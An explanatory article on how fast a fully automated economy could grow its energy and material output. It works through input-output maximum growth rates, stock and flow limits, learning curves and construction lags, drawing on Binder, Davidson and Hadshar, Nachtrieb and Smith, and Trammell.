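# Physical, material and economic limits on resource production by advanced AI systems

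## What limits resource production: stocks, flows, speed and cost

Resource production means extracting energy and materials from nature and turning them into usable things. It includes mining ore, pumping oil, capturing sunlight, smelting metal, and building the machines that do this work. The supply of workers has always limited it, because a country can add excavators and furnaces but cannot manufacture the people to run them. Some researchers expect AI systems and robots to take over that labour one day. If machines did all the work, other limits would determine how much energy and material a society could produce, and how soon.

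Full automation here means that AI and robots can do every task that physical production needs, including making more robots and chips. This is a premise, which nobody has achieved as of December 2026. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes one of the boldest cases for fast growth after full automation, yet calls present systems "not close to AGI", meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Claims about an automated economy are therefore conditional on full automation and do not include a date for it.

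The premise matters because it changes how much output can usefully be reinvested. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, according to Binder, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Saving more would not help much, because there would be too few workers to staff new factories. If factories could also produce their own workforce, output could be reinvested in more capacity, and growth would compound.

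### Physical output and GDP

Physical output is the quantity of goods, materials and energy produced, whereas gross domestic product (GDP) weights those quantities by price. The two have grown at different rates. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) reports that over the past 75 years world energy demand grew six-fold and the world economy 14-fold, which works out at roughly 2.4 and 3.5 per cent a year.

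Full automation could pull them much further apart, for a reason that Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, sets out. Growth in real consumption, the core of real GDP, is an average of the growth rates of all goods, each weighted by its share of spending:

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of good i and σᵢ is its share of spending. Goods that become very plentiful tend to become very cheap, so their share of spending shrinks. Suppose the output of manufactured goods doubles every year but they take only 2 per cent of spending, while everything else grows at 1 per cent. Average growth is then about 3 per cent, close to the world economy's 3.1 per cent growth in 2025 according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). GDP growth would look ordinary even though manufacturing output had doubled in a year.

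In Trammell's own, starker example, an economy produces only food, and the supply grows at 5 per cent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, whose supply grows at 1 per cent. People have as much food as before, and music as well, but GDP growth falls towards 1 per cent as spending shifts to music.

For questions about mines, power stations and waste heat, physical output is the better measure, which is why Binder uses it. However, adding tonnes of steel to kilowatt-hours requires choosing weights. If every industry grows at the same rate, as in the steady-growth calculations that researchers mostly rely on, any weights give the same growth rate. But during a build-up from today's economy, some industries grow much faster than others, so the choice of weights matters. Physical output also doesn't measure welfare, since a tonne of steel counts the same in a hospital as in a tank.

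### Speed limits and ceilings

A speed limit restricts how fast production can grow, while a ceiling restricts how large it can become, no matter how long it takes. People who argue about explosive growth often misunderstand each other because one means a speed limit and the other means a ceiling.

The basic limit on how fast production can grow is the time equipment takes to reproduce itself. If a complex of mines, mills and factories takes a year to build a copy of itself, it cannot double in a month, however much ore it has. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady growth an economy can sustain with given production methods if it reinvests everything. This is called the economy's maximum growth rate, or von Neumann growth rate. The data for this calculation come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry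 to make its product.

Energy imposes a similar constraint. The embodied energy of a kilogram of material, or of a finished item, is the energy used to produce it from raw resources. The energy payback time of a solar farm or power station is the time it needs to deliver as much energy as it took to build. A solar farm with a one-year payback time cannot, on its own, power the building of a copy in less than a year.

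Both stocks and flows limit resource production. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, compare a stock to a fuel tank. Coal, uranium and the heavy hydrogen in seawater are stocks because each exists in a fixed amount, so using them faster exhausts them sooner. Sunlight is a flow, which won't run out on any timescale of interest but arrives at a fixed rate. An economy that grows to the limit set by a flow can stay at that size, while one that runs on a stock of fuel has to shrink or switch to another source when the stock is gone.

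Metals don't fit neatly into either category, because they are a stock that use does not destroy. Binder's longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, notes that nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use in buildings and equipment. With good recycling, a finite amount of copper limits how much equipment can exist at one time but does little to limit how many years that equipment can run.

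### Physical, material and economic limits

Limits also differ in what causes them. Physical limits come from the laws of nature and from geometry. For example, a planet's size limits how much sunlight it can intercept. Material limits come from what the Earth's crust contains and in what form. Economic limits come from what people own, want, pay for and permit.

A limit on resource production is economic if it would disappear if labour were free, capital plentiful and everyone willing. A limit that would remain is material if producers could get round it by using another substance or a poorer deposit, with some extra energy and equipment. It is physical if nothing could get round it.

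*The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a calculation in which labour costs nothing, and the growth rate stays finite because factories must still produce the next factories. The test's assumption that capital is plentiful is stronger, and it is the test's main weakness, because capital has to be produced and that takes time. A limit classed as economic under the test may therefore still last for years, so it should also be labelled as either a speed limit or a ceiling.

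Real cases usually involve more than one kind of limit, as the wait for transformers shows. A power station needs a large transformer to raise its voltage for the grid. Power Magazine gives an average wait in the United States of 144 weeks for these generator step-up units in mid-2025, and ColoradoBiz gives more than 160 weeks by early 2026. pv magazine USA (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity units, which analysts at the consultancy PwC attribute to surging demand and raw material shortages. The transformer is a weak link, meaning a task or input that other inputs replace poorly, so that its scarcity limits total output. Extra turbines are no use to a plant that cannot connect to the grid. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. When it is below one, the scarcer input increasingly sets the limit, and for turbines and transformers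 it must be close to zero.

The queue would mostly disappear under the test. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie blames American factory capacity that cannot keep pace with demand, and with free labour and ample capital, willing firms would build more of it. The queue is therefore an economic limit and a speed limit. The same reasoning applies to the raw material shortages if what is missing is steel-mill capacity, but it would not apply if the shortage were of copper in the ground.

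Copper production is limited by ore grade, the share of an ore's mass that is the wanted metal. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent today, so a kilogram of copper that once took about 50 kilograms of ore now takes about 200. Free labour would make mining cheaper but would not remove this limit, because each kilogram of copper would still require moving and crushing four times as much rock as in 1900, with machines that wear out and use power. The limit is material because more energy and equipment can push it back.

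The amount of a mineral available to mine also depends on economics. Geologists distinguish reserves, which miners can extract profitably today, from resources, which also include known or inferred deposits that miners cannot yet extract profitably. Copper reserves are about 980 million tonnes, while estimates of total resources, including undiscovered deposits, run to 5 or 6 billion tonnes. Cheap robot labour would make some of the remaining copper profitable to mine and so add it to reserves, which means that current reserves are not a fixed limit on production.

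Planetary overheating is perhaps the hardest limit to classify, because it is partly physical and partly a matter of permission. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as waste heat, which a planet or a machine must radiate away. A planet that has to shed more heat must become warmer, regardless of wages or goodwill. Nachtrieb and Smith put their limit at a surface temperature of 100 °C, where water boils. People would presumably want to stop long before that, and the temperature at which they stop is a matter of permission. Assuming "everyone willing" therefore gives only the highest possible limit, and any limit that matters in practice is well below it. Warming from carbon dioxide is a separate problem, since a willing world with plenty of capital could change its energy sources and stop adding to it.

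### The arithmetic of doubling

Output growing at a continuous rate g has a doubling time of ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g. World energy demand grew by 1.3 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA, and at that rate it would double in about 53 years. Doubling in one year would require continuous growth of about 69 per cent a year.

The world used 654 exajoules (EJ) of primary energy in 2024, according to the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* (2025). Primary energy is the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion, and an exajoule is a billion billion joules. Nachtrieb and Smith use a baseline of 633 EJ, which excludes waste and the firewood and other traditional biomass that households burn. Either figure averages about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts, over the year.

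At last year's growth rate, the economy would take more than five centuries to reach a thousand times its present size, when it would use some 650,000 EJ a year. If output doubled every year, it would take ten years, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024.

Growth in use also shortens the time that stocks last. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for the world's resources of coal, oil, gas and uranium add up to about 644,000 EJ, nine-tenths of it coal. That would cover present energy use for roughly a thousand years. If use grows at a rate r from a starting level D, a stock R lasts for (1/r) × ln(1 + rR/D) years, which falls quickly as r rises. The last column of the table assumes that these fuels supply all energy.

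| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Time to a thousandfold increase | Time until the fuels run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never doubles | never | about 1,000 years |
| 1.3% | 53 years | 530 years | 204 years |
| 15% | 4.6 years | 46 years | 34 years |
| 35% | 2 years | 20 years | 17 years |
| 69% | 1 year | 10 years | 9.5 years |

The formula is simpler for a flow. Nachtrieb and Smith write the time to reach a ceiling as k/r, where k is the natural logarithm of the ceiling divided by present use and r is the growth rate. For all the sunlight that the Earth intercepts, k is about 9, or 13 doublings. For the Sun's entire output, which is some two billion times larger, k is only about 31. Because k is a logarithm, errors in the ceiling have little effect on the date. An estimate ten times too low makes the date 3.3 doublings too early, whereas halving the growth rate doubles the wait.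 There is also little warning, since an economy four doublings from a ceiling is using only 6 per cent of it.

These calculations are not forecasts, because they assume that the growth rate never falls, and growth could slow as an economy nears a limit. The 15 per cent that Nachtrieb and Smith use for AI-driven growth is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, which they estimate was only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity use in 2024. Applying that rate to all energy use is a large extrapolation. The calculations do show that the size of a limit is little help in estimating when an economy will reach it unless a growth rate is also specified.

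### Where the main views divide

Forecasts of that growth rate differ widely. Binder expects the physical output of a fully automated economy to double roughly every year. Davidson and Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe the same loop of robot factories building more and better robot factories, and MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect explosive industrial expansion to follow once AI speeds up research. Many economists expect much slower growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary study of American growth, argue that weak links limit the explosion, because abundance in some tasks adds little while other essential tasks stay scarce. Nachtrieb and Smith take a physicist's view, in which the growth rate mainly determines how soon production reaches the planet's limits. These positions conflict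 less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities and rest on partly different premises. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats forecasts of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen, "a claim about technology rather than economics". That is fair to arguments based on tasks that machines cannot do, but it does not apply to every forecast of slow growth. Trammell thinks that even if everything were automated and the number of machines grew very fast, real GDP could grow more slowly than it does today, because spending would shift to new goods whose supply grows slowly.

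## How fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own equipment

Extra machines add less and less output when there are too few workers to run them, which economists call diminishing returns to capital. Under full automation, machines would also do the workers' jobs, so doubling the machines could double output. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise growth dramatically. Automating research, so that machines can also improve themselves, would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it alone.

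Even in a fully automated economy, no single machine could reproduce itself. A lathe makes parts for other machines, a power station runs the lathe, and the steel in both comes from a mill whose machinery contains lathe-cut parts. Only the whole set of industries can reproduce itself, so the time this takes depends on the requirements of every industry in the set.

### The maximum growth rate

An input-output table works like a book of recipes, with one recipe per industry. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. Three tables describe what the industries need for each unit of that output. A holds the inputs they use up, such as the ore and electricity that go into steel. B holds the equipment and buildings they must have, and D holds the part of that equipment that wears out each year. If the economy grows at a rate g and nobody consumes anything, output has to cover inputs,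 wear and new equipment:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The last term contains g because an industry that grows by 60 per cent a year must add 60 per cent to its equipment each year. Rearranging gives

(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x as it is. Each entry of the matrix on the left is the amount of one good, counted through the whole supply chain, that goes into one extra unit of another industry's yearly capacity. Mathematicians call this an eigenvalue problem: the task is to find a mix of outputs that the matrix scales up or down without changing its proportions. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the largest eigenvalue comes with a mix in which no output is negative, and that eigenvalue is 1/g. Industries whose products the others don't need, such as toy-making, drop out of the mix.

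### An economy with two goods

Suppose an economy makes only energy and machines, and the machines never wear out. Producing a unit of energy uses up 0.1 units of energy, and producing a machine uses up 0.3. A yearly unit of energy output needs two machines, while a yearly output of one machine needs one. If E and M are the yearly outputs of energy and machines, the two balances are:

E = 0.1E + 0.3M, so M = 3E

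M = g(2E + M)

Putting M = 3E into the second line gives 3E = 5gE, so the growth rate g is 0.6 a year and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.6, or 1.16 years. For example, an economy producing 100 units of energy and 300 machines a year uses 200 machines to produce energy and 300 to make machines. It adds 300 machines a year to a stock of 500, which is growth of 60%.

Moving machines from one industry to the other could not make the economy grow faster for long. Suppose a unit of energy is worth 4/3 of a machine. Two machines in the energy industry produce 0.9 units of energy a year after the industry's own use. This energy is worth 1.2 machines, or 0.6 per machine employed. A machine in machine-making produces one machine a year and uses energy worth 0.4 of a machine, which also leaves 0.6. Every machine therefore adds 0.6 of its own value a year in either industry, so no rearrangement can keep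 growth above that rate.

Changing the recipes does raise it, though by less than one might guess.

| Change to the example | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.16 years |
| Energy needs half as many machines | 0.75 | 0.92 years |
| Machine-making needs half as many machines | 0.86 | 0.81 years |
| Both need half as many machines | 1.20 | 0.58 years |
| Energy needs no machines at all | 1.00 | 0.69 years |
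| A tenth of all machines wears out each year | 0.50 | 1.39 years |

Even if producing energy required no machinery, growth would not exceed 1.0 per year, because a machine would still take a year to make another machine. Growth doubles only when the machinery requirement halves in both the energy and machinery industries.

### The American economy as a self-copying machine

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same calculation to the American economy of 2017, the latest year with detailed tables, divided into 398 sectors. The data on inputs come from those tables, and the data on equipment come from the government's estimates of fixed assets. Binder's series also counts the roads, water systems and public power utilities that industry relies on, which raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

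In the model's central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it works round the clock, so replacing each worker costs only $7,500. The $30,000 price assumes mass production. Binder notes that the robot maker Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500 and that Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. Davidson and Hadshar put production costs in 2025 at $30,000 to $150,000. None of these machines can yet do a human worker's job, so their prices are only a guide to what a capable one would cost.

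Replacing any worker, manual or not, also requires computing hardware. The model uses the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server can run for all 8,760 hours in a year, while people work only about 2,000, so one eight-chip server can replace about 130 workers. The server costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, or about $3,300 per worker. Robot and computing hardware together cost about $11,000 for each manual worker replaced, compared with a worker's pay of $70,000 a year in the model.

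The growth rate also depends on how many hours plants run. The table gives the results as revised on 9 May 2026, when new figures for robots and computing lowered them moderately. "Full capacity" means that no machines sit idle during existing shifts. "Emergency" means round-the-clock operation, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. The last column gives the rate if nothing ever stops.

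| Maximum growth rate per year | Current operation | Full capacity | Emergency | All 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robot and computing costs | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| And double the equipment for mining and fuels | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| And delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

An automated economy would probably operate somewhere between the last two columns, since robots could change tools and repair machines faster than people do. After all the adjustments, its doubling time would be between 1.2 years and nine months if nobody consumed any of the output. If machines wore out in proportion to use rather than simply with age, the free-labour rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower in emergency operation and 9 points lower in the non-stop case.

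In an economy growing this fast, construction makes up 19.5 per cent of output, compared with 4.7 per cent today. Machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent, while robot manufacturing takes only 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent. A robot can repay its cost in six weeks at a wage of $30 an hour, but the economy takes about a year to double because robots are a small part of what has to be copied. Most of that year goes into copying buildings, machine tools and furnaces.

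In the revised tables, a tenfold increase in robot and computing costs cuts the growth rate in emergency operation from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthens the doubling time from about eleven months to a year and a half. This is a larger effect than Binder suggests in the essay version of the argument, which says such an increase would not significantly affect growth. Computing costs could also rise more than tenfold. Carlsmith's plausible range for computing needs covers four orders of magnitude, and its upper end is a hundred times the central figure. At that level, the computing for one worker would cost about $330,000. Falling chip prices would reduce that cost, but the calculation deliberately excludes technical progress.

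To check whether the United States is a special case, *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are distorted, the growth rates range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France. The average is 0.54, a doubling time of 1.3 years, so the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to American industry. However, the sample omits China, the largest manufacturer, and the countries in it use broadly similar factories and accounting rules. An error built into the method would also appear in every country's result.

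### Dollars standing in for steel

The tables are in dollars, but the question is about physical quantities such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. Using dollars does not by itself distort the growth rate. If every sector made one product and sold it at one price, a change in that price would alter the sector's inputs per dollar of output and other sectors' spending on its product in offsetting ways, so the growth rate would stay the same.

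But real sectors make many products. The electronics sector, for example, makes both games consoles and machine-tool controllers, and a self-copying economy would need only the controllers. The American figure gives a rough idea of how much grouping products together matters. It is 0.54 in the international comparison, which uses 45 sectors, and 0.61 with 398 sectors, although the two calculations also use somewhat different capital data. The government publishes equipment figures for only about 70 industries, so each of the 398 sectors is assigned the average for its group.

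The capital figures also understate how much equipment is needed per unit of output, because they are net of depreciation. A half-depreciated lathe counts as half a lathe even if it still cuts nearly as much metal as a new one. This makes growth look faster than it would be. The same accounts overstate wear, which makes growth look slower, because much of the depreciation they record is obsolescence. Understating the equipment probably matters more, since at these growth rates most new machines add capacity and only a few replace old ones.

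If industries needed twice as much equipment as the tables imply, growth would fall by roughly half, and the economy would still double every two to three years. Errors of that kind could make it hard to tell a doubling time of nine months from one of fifteen, but they could not stretch a doubling time of one year to the five decades that world energy demand would take to double at its present growth rate.

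### New recipes and old ones

The calculation also assumes that every industry keeps using the same inputs per unit of output as in 2017. This assumption has worked well over short periods. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output analysis, used his tables to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. But five years of ordinary growth is an easier test than an economy in which labour costs almost nothing and machinery takes sixteen times its present share of output.

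Limiting the choice of production methods can only make the growth estimate too low, because an economy with more methods available can always keep using the old ones. Part 3 of the series estimates how much a wider choice would raise growth, counting only methods that exist or once existed. Its central range for the maximum growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

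Much of the gain comes from removing equipment and services that factories need only because people work there. Offices are the largest item, followed by management and administration, and then by smaller items such as driver's cabs, locker rooms and car parks. Removing them, and assuming that builders match the fastest construction times on record, gives a growth rate of 0.88. The removals are the most certain of the changes, because a site without people doesn't need services such as payroll.

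Three further changes bring the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41, a doubling time of about six months. The first is better management. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from its inputs than the average plant, and the estimate assumes that AI could close about a third of the gap. The second is less durable equipment. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in thirty years, so building a machine to last that long wastes material that could have gone into more machines. The third is using more robot labour and less fixed machinery, because robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the present wage.

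These three rest on weaker evidence. Economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, and applying their results here assumes that the same relationship holds when the price of labour falls by more than 90%. For the flimsier equipment, the AI model Claude estimated how far each type could be slimmed down, and its estimates are not based on measurements.

The American economy's maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, even though industry became far more productive. Most of that progress came from replacing workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the amount of equipment needed to make each tonne of steel. Cheap robots make the older methods attractive again. Part 3 therefore allows a choice among the production methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for each of 97 comparable goods. Choosing a year means accepting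 all of its inputs, so a 1972 aluminium smelter comes with 1972 construction, but robots and chips always come from 2017.

The growth rate is 1.12 if the comparison leaves out equipment meant for people and covers only goods that have changed little and are measured in physical units, such as electricity. Adding the less certain goods, along with better management and flimsier equipment, raises it to between 1.69 and 1.84. The first figure is more reliable, because the second compares some products by inflation-adjusted sales, which capture changes in quality poorly. A doubling time of seven or eight months therefore has reasonable support, whereas four or five months would require every uncertain gain to occur. None of these estimates allows for the different mix of ores and fuels that the new recipes would use.

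### Two shortcuts to the same answer

In 2025, Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar starting speed with a much simpler method, in what they call a rough research note. They divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising each of them in real time. In the second, robots replace the workers and factories can copy themselves. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things very quickly.

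The first stage raises output only once. The estimate that it would bring physical output to roughly ten times today's level combines a doubling of worker productivity, a tripling from better-run firms, and another doubling as office workers move to manual jobs. This looks too high. The best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers, so the first two factors overlap, and the evidence on management used in Part 3 suggests that only about a third of the gap between plants can be closed. Tenfold output would also need far more materials and power, which workers would still lack even with better instructions.

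For the second stage, they ask how quickly factories produce output worth as much as their own capital. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so if all that value were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. They estimate that running the plants day and night and managing them better would shorten this to a year or less. This shortcut is limited because it covers only manufacturing. In the two-good economy, machine-makers could copy their own machines in a year, but the whole economy grew at a rate of only 0.6 because it also had to build its energy supply. Input-output tables are the better method because they include power stations, mines and roads.

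The other shortcut estimates how long a robot would take to do work worth its own price. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would repay its price in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this estimate because the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that makes it. Factory owners now spread that cost over ten years. If robots doubled every year, owners would have to recover it in one, making the factory cost per robot ten times as high. After allowing for cheaper labour in robot production, Davidson and Hadshar again estimate about a year, but they put less weight on this method.

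Wages are a weak basis for estimating how fast robots could build more robots. Robots would earn today's wages only while they were scarce, and a robot that has earned $100,000 has not yet produced the steel and motors for its successor. Davidson and Hadshar's agreement with Binder's figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work on Binder's series, with suggesting the comparison of value added with capital. They mention that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, but a much larger economy supplied the materials, power and workers for that growth, and a whole economy has no such outside source.

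### From one year to a few days

Davidson and Hadshar argue that the doubling time would keep shrinking, eventually to days or weeks. They extrapolate from learning curves, which describe how a product's cost falls as producers make more of it. In most of the industries they list, the cost halves after production doubles one to ten times. For robots, they assume one to five doublings, with three as the middle case. They also assume that the number of robots grows twice as fast when robots cost half as much to make.

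They then estimate how much room there is for learning. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth powered robots that each used 100 watts, as a human body does, the planet could support 10¹⁴ of them, a billion times as many. Over a billionfold increase, a doubling time of one year falls to about six days in the cautious case and nine hours in the middle case. In the fastest case it falls below a second, which is absurd and suggests that the method fails at some point before the increase reaches a billionfold.

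The choice of starting point is the most doubtful step. Humanoid robots are new, so they have a billionfold increase ahead of them, but they are a small part of the equipment that has to be copied. Industry has been making steel, motors, buildings and power stations for over a century, so much of the learning has already happened. World energy use is about 20 terawatts, so an economy running on 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth would use only about 500 times as much energy as today's. Applying the same learning curves to that smaller increase gives much longer doubling times.

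| Doublings of production needed to halve the cost | Doubling time after a billionfold increase | Doubling time after a 500-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6.6 weeks |
| 1 | under a second | 18 hours |

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other type of equipment with a slower learning curve could hold growth back. The second column of doubling times is only a rough correction, since it treats all equipment as one product, but it lengthens the middle case from hours to weeks.

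The inference from lower costs to faster growth is also shaky. In the two-good economy, halving the machinery needed to make machines raised growth from 0.6 to 0.86, well short of double, because the energy industry had not improved. Costs can also fall without reducing the equipment needed for production. Much past learning saved labour, which full automation makes nearly free, and the American tables show that decades of such progress lowered the maximum growth rate. Learning that saves machinery, energy and materials would have the effect that Davidson and Hadshar expect, but ordinary learning curves do not distinguish it from learning that saves labour.

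The middle figure of three doublings comes from a study of the whole economy that tracked cumulative spending on research, not the number of units produced. Using it for robots assumes that research doubles whenever the number of robots does, which may be fair if AI does the research. A superintelligent AI might also learn more from each robot it built. In the discussion with readers that accompanies Davidson and Hadshar, Davidson treats this as a single jump, in which an AI that learned ten times as much per robot would reach a given doubling time with a tenth of the robots and then follow the same curve.

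Biology provides a separate argument for doubling times of days. Two fruit flies in ideal conditions can become about 200 adults in eight days, a doubling time of little more than a day, and a rat population can double in about six weeks. Both animals have brains and respond to their surroundings, unlike bacteria, which double in hours. Small things can also grow faster because they have more surface relative to their mass, so they can take in material more quickly.

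Flies show that complicated physical objects can copy themselves in days. But they eat yeast and rotting fruit, concentrated food that other organisms have made, while an industrial economy has to make its own equivalent from rock, air and sunlight. Flies also can't smelt copper or follow instructions to build a power station. When a reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest design, Davidson agreed that the biological figures are not a true upper bound and could be wrong in either direction. Doubling in weeks is therefore conceivable with technology that nobody has built, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for doubling in one year, which comes from existing machines.

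### A possible rate and a likely one

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but thinks they give very little indication of how likely it is. The same is true of any maximum growth rate, because the calculation assumes full automation, full reinvestment and no prohibitions without estimating how likely any of them is. In the exchange with readers, Davidson similarly concedes that doublings would take five times as long if people kept reinvesting only a fifth of output.

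The calculation shows that, under full automation, the time machines need to make more machines would not by itself limit growth in physical output to 3 per cent a year. Scarce inputs, lack of demand or a legal ban might still do so. The present mix of industries could also slow growth for a while, because the calculated maximum applies only to an economy that has already shifted towards heavy industry, and today's economy devotes about a sixteenth of the required share of output to machinery.

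## Delays in building up from today's economy

An economy set up to produce consumer goods and services could not start growing at its maximum rate, even if it were fully automated tomorrow. Binder points out that the machine tools needed to build more robots are in short supply. The industries that make equipment would have to expand first, and each new mill or power station would take months or years to build. Davidson and Hadshar expect industrial growth to take off later than AI-driven progress in AI research, and to be slower at first.

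### How a lag lowers the growth rate

Suppose an economy's equipment can produce 60 per cent of its own amount in new equipment each year, and the economy reinvests all of it. If new equipment starts work at once, the growth rate is 0.6 a year. If it takes a year to come into service, the equipment that starts work today came out of last year's output, when the economy was smaller. Let K be the stock of equipment, A the growth rate without any delay, and τ the lag in years:

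dK/dt = A × K(t − τ)

When the economy grows steadily at a rate g, its size τ years ago was e^(−gτ) times its present size. That gives

g = A × e^(−gτ)

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes last year's economy smaller relative to this year's, so the same delay slows growth more. With A = 0.6 and a one-year lag, trying g = 0.6 gives a right-hand side of 0.33, below the guess, and trying g = 0.3 gives 0.44, above the guess. The two sides agree at about 0.40, which means a doubling time of 1.7 years, compared with 1.2 years without the lag.

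| Lag | Growth rate with present machines (A = 0.6) | With machines twice as productive | With machines ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.20 | 6.00 |
| 6 months | 0.47 | 0.80 | 2.10 |
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.43 |
| 2 years | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.93 |

Machines that are ten times as productive make the economy grow ten times as fast if there is no lag, but only about three times as fast if there is a two-year lag. Once the lag is longer than the doubling time, shortening it does more for growth than improving the machines. Lags are therefore another problem for forecasts of doubling times measured in days. If equipment took a month to install, an economy that doubled every week would double more than four times before new equipment was installed. To keep up that growth, its machines would need to be about twenty times as productive as they would with no lag.

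Most factories take one to two years to build, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, although Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Robot crews working round the clock might finish a typical plant in three to six months. The effective lag is only about half the construction time, because builders use the materials gradually throughout construction. Some steps would take time however many robots were on site: concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and engineers at a new chip factory have to find out why so many of the first chips fail.

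With round-the-clock operation, a six-month lag for buildings lowers the maximum American growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68 a year, and a two-year lag lowers it to 0.49. If other equipment also takes six months to arrive and start work, the rate with the two-year lag falls to 0.46. Such delays barely show up in ordinary accounts, because at an interest rate of 5 per cent a two-year wait adds only about 10 per cent to the cost of a factory. But in an economy growing at 0.8 a year, the materials tied up in the factory could have gone into industry that grew nearly fivefold over those two years.

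### The first doubling and the later ones

Even without lags, starting from a small base takes time. Suppose investors put a share s of today's output each year into a separate automated sector, which grows at a rate g and reinvests everything it makes. Suppose also that producing a year's output takes equipment worth v years of output. The automated sector matches the old economy, and so doubles total output, after

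t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s)

years. The United States invests about 13 per cent of its GDP in buildings, equipment and housing. If all of that went to the automated sector, with g at 0.6 and v at 3, the first doubling would take 4.5 years. If investors supplied only a thousandth of GDP, it would take 12.5 years. Investment 130 times smaller makes the wait less than three times as long, because the automated sector soon supplies most of its own equipment.

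Binder has also modelled the build-up in more detail, dividing the American economy into 71 sectors. An imaginary planner decides how much each sector produces and what new equipment it receives. No sector can produce more than its installed equipment allows, and households keep consuming what they consume today. The planner's final aim makes little difference to most of the build-up. According to the turnpike theorem, the quickest way to reach a distant goal is to shift first to the fastest-growing mix of industries, keep that mix for most of the time, and turn towards the goal near the end. Similarly, drivers on a long journey use the motorway even when it is not the most direct route.

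Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because it is now small compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity output takes much longer to double, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. Since every other industry needs energy, the model uses the output of utilities, which supply electricity, piped gas and water, as its measure of growth.

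| Years until utilities reach | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present operating hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| With robot and computing costs | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| With those costs and round-the-clock operation | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Running plants day and night shortens the first doubling by nearly two years, while replacing workers lengthens it by only about two months. With round-the-clock operation, the second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third takes 1.1, by which time the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix. The model's long-run doubling time is about one year.

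These figures assume that new equipment works as soon as it is made. A lag of half a year for buildings and about five weeks for machinery lengthens the first doubling in the round-the-clock case from 2.4 years to about four. If everything took a full year to enter service, the first doubling would take 5.6 years. Extra saving could not make up for these delays, because the equipment-making industries cannot expand any faster once the savings rate reaches about 70 per cent.

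The economy has some $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but in the model, taking apart what it no longer needs saves a few months at most, even on the unrealistic assumption that every component keeps its full value. Most existing equipment makes things that people still want, so the planner can't remove it without lowering living standards. Much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories. Postponing purchases of cars, appliances and other durable goods hardly helps either, since they make up less than 2 per cent of consumption.

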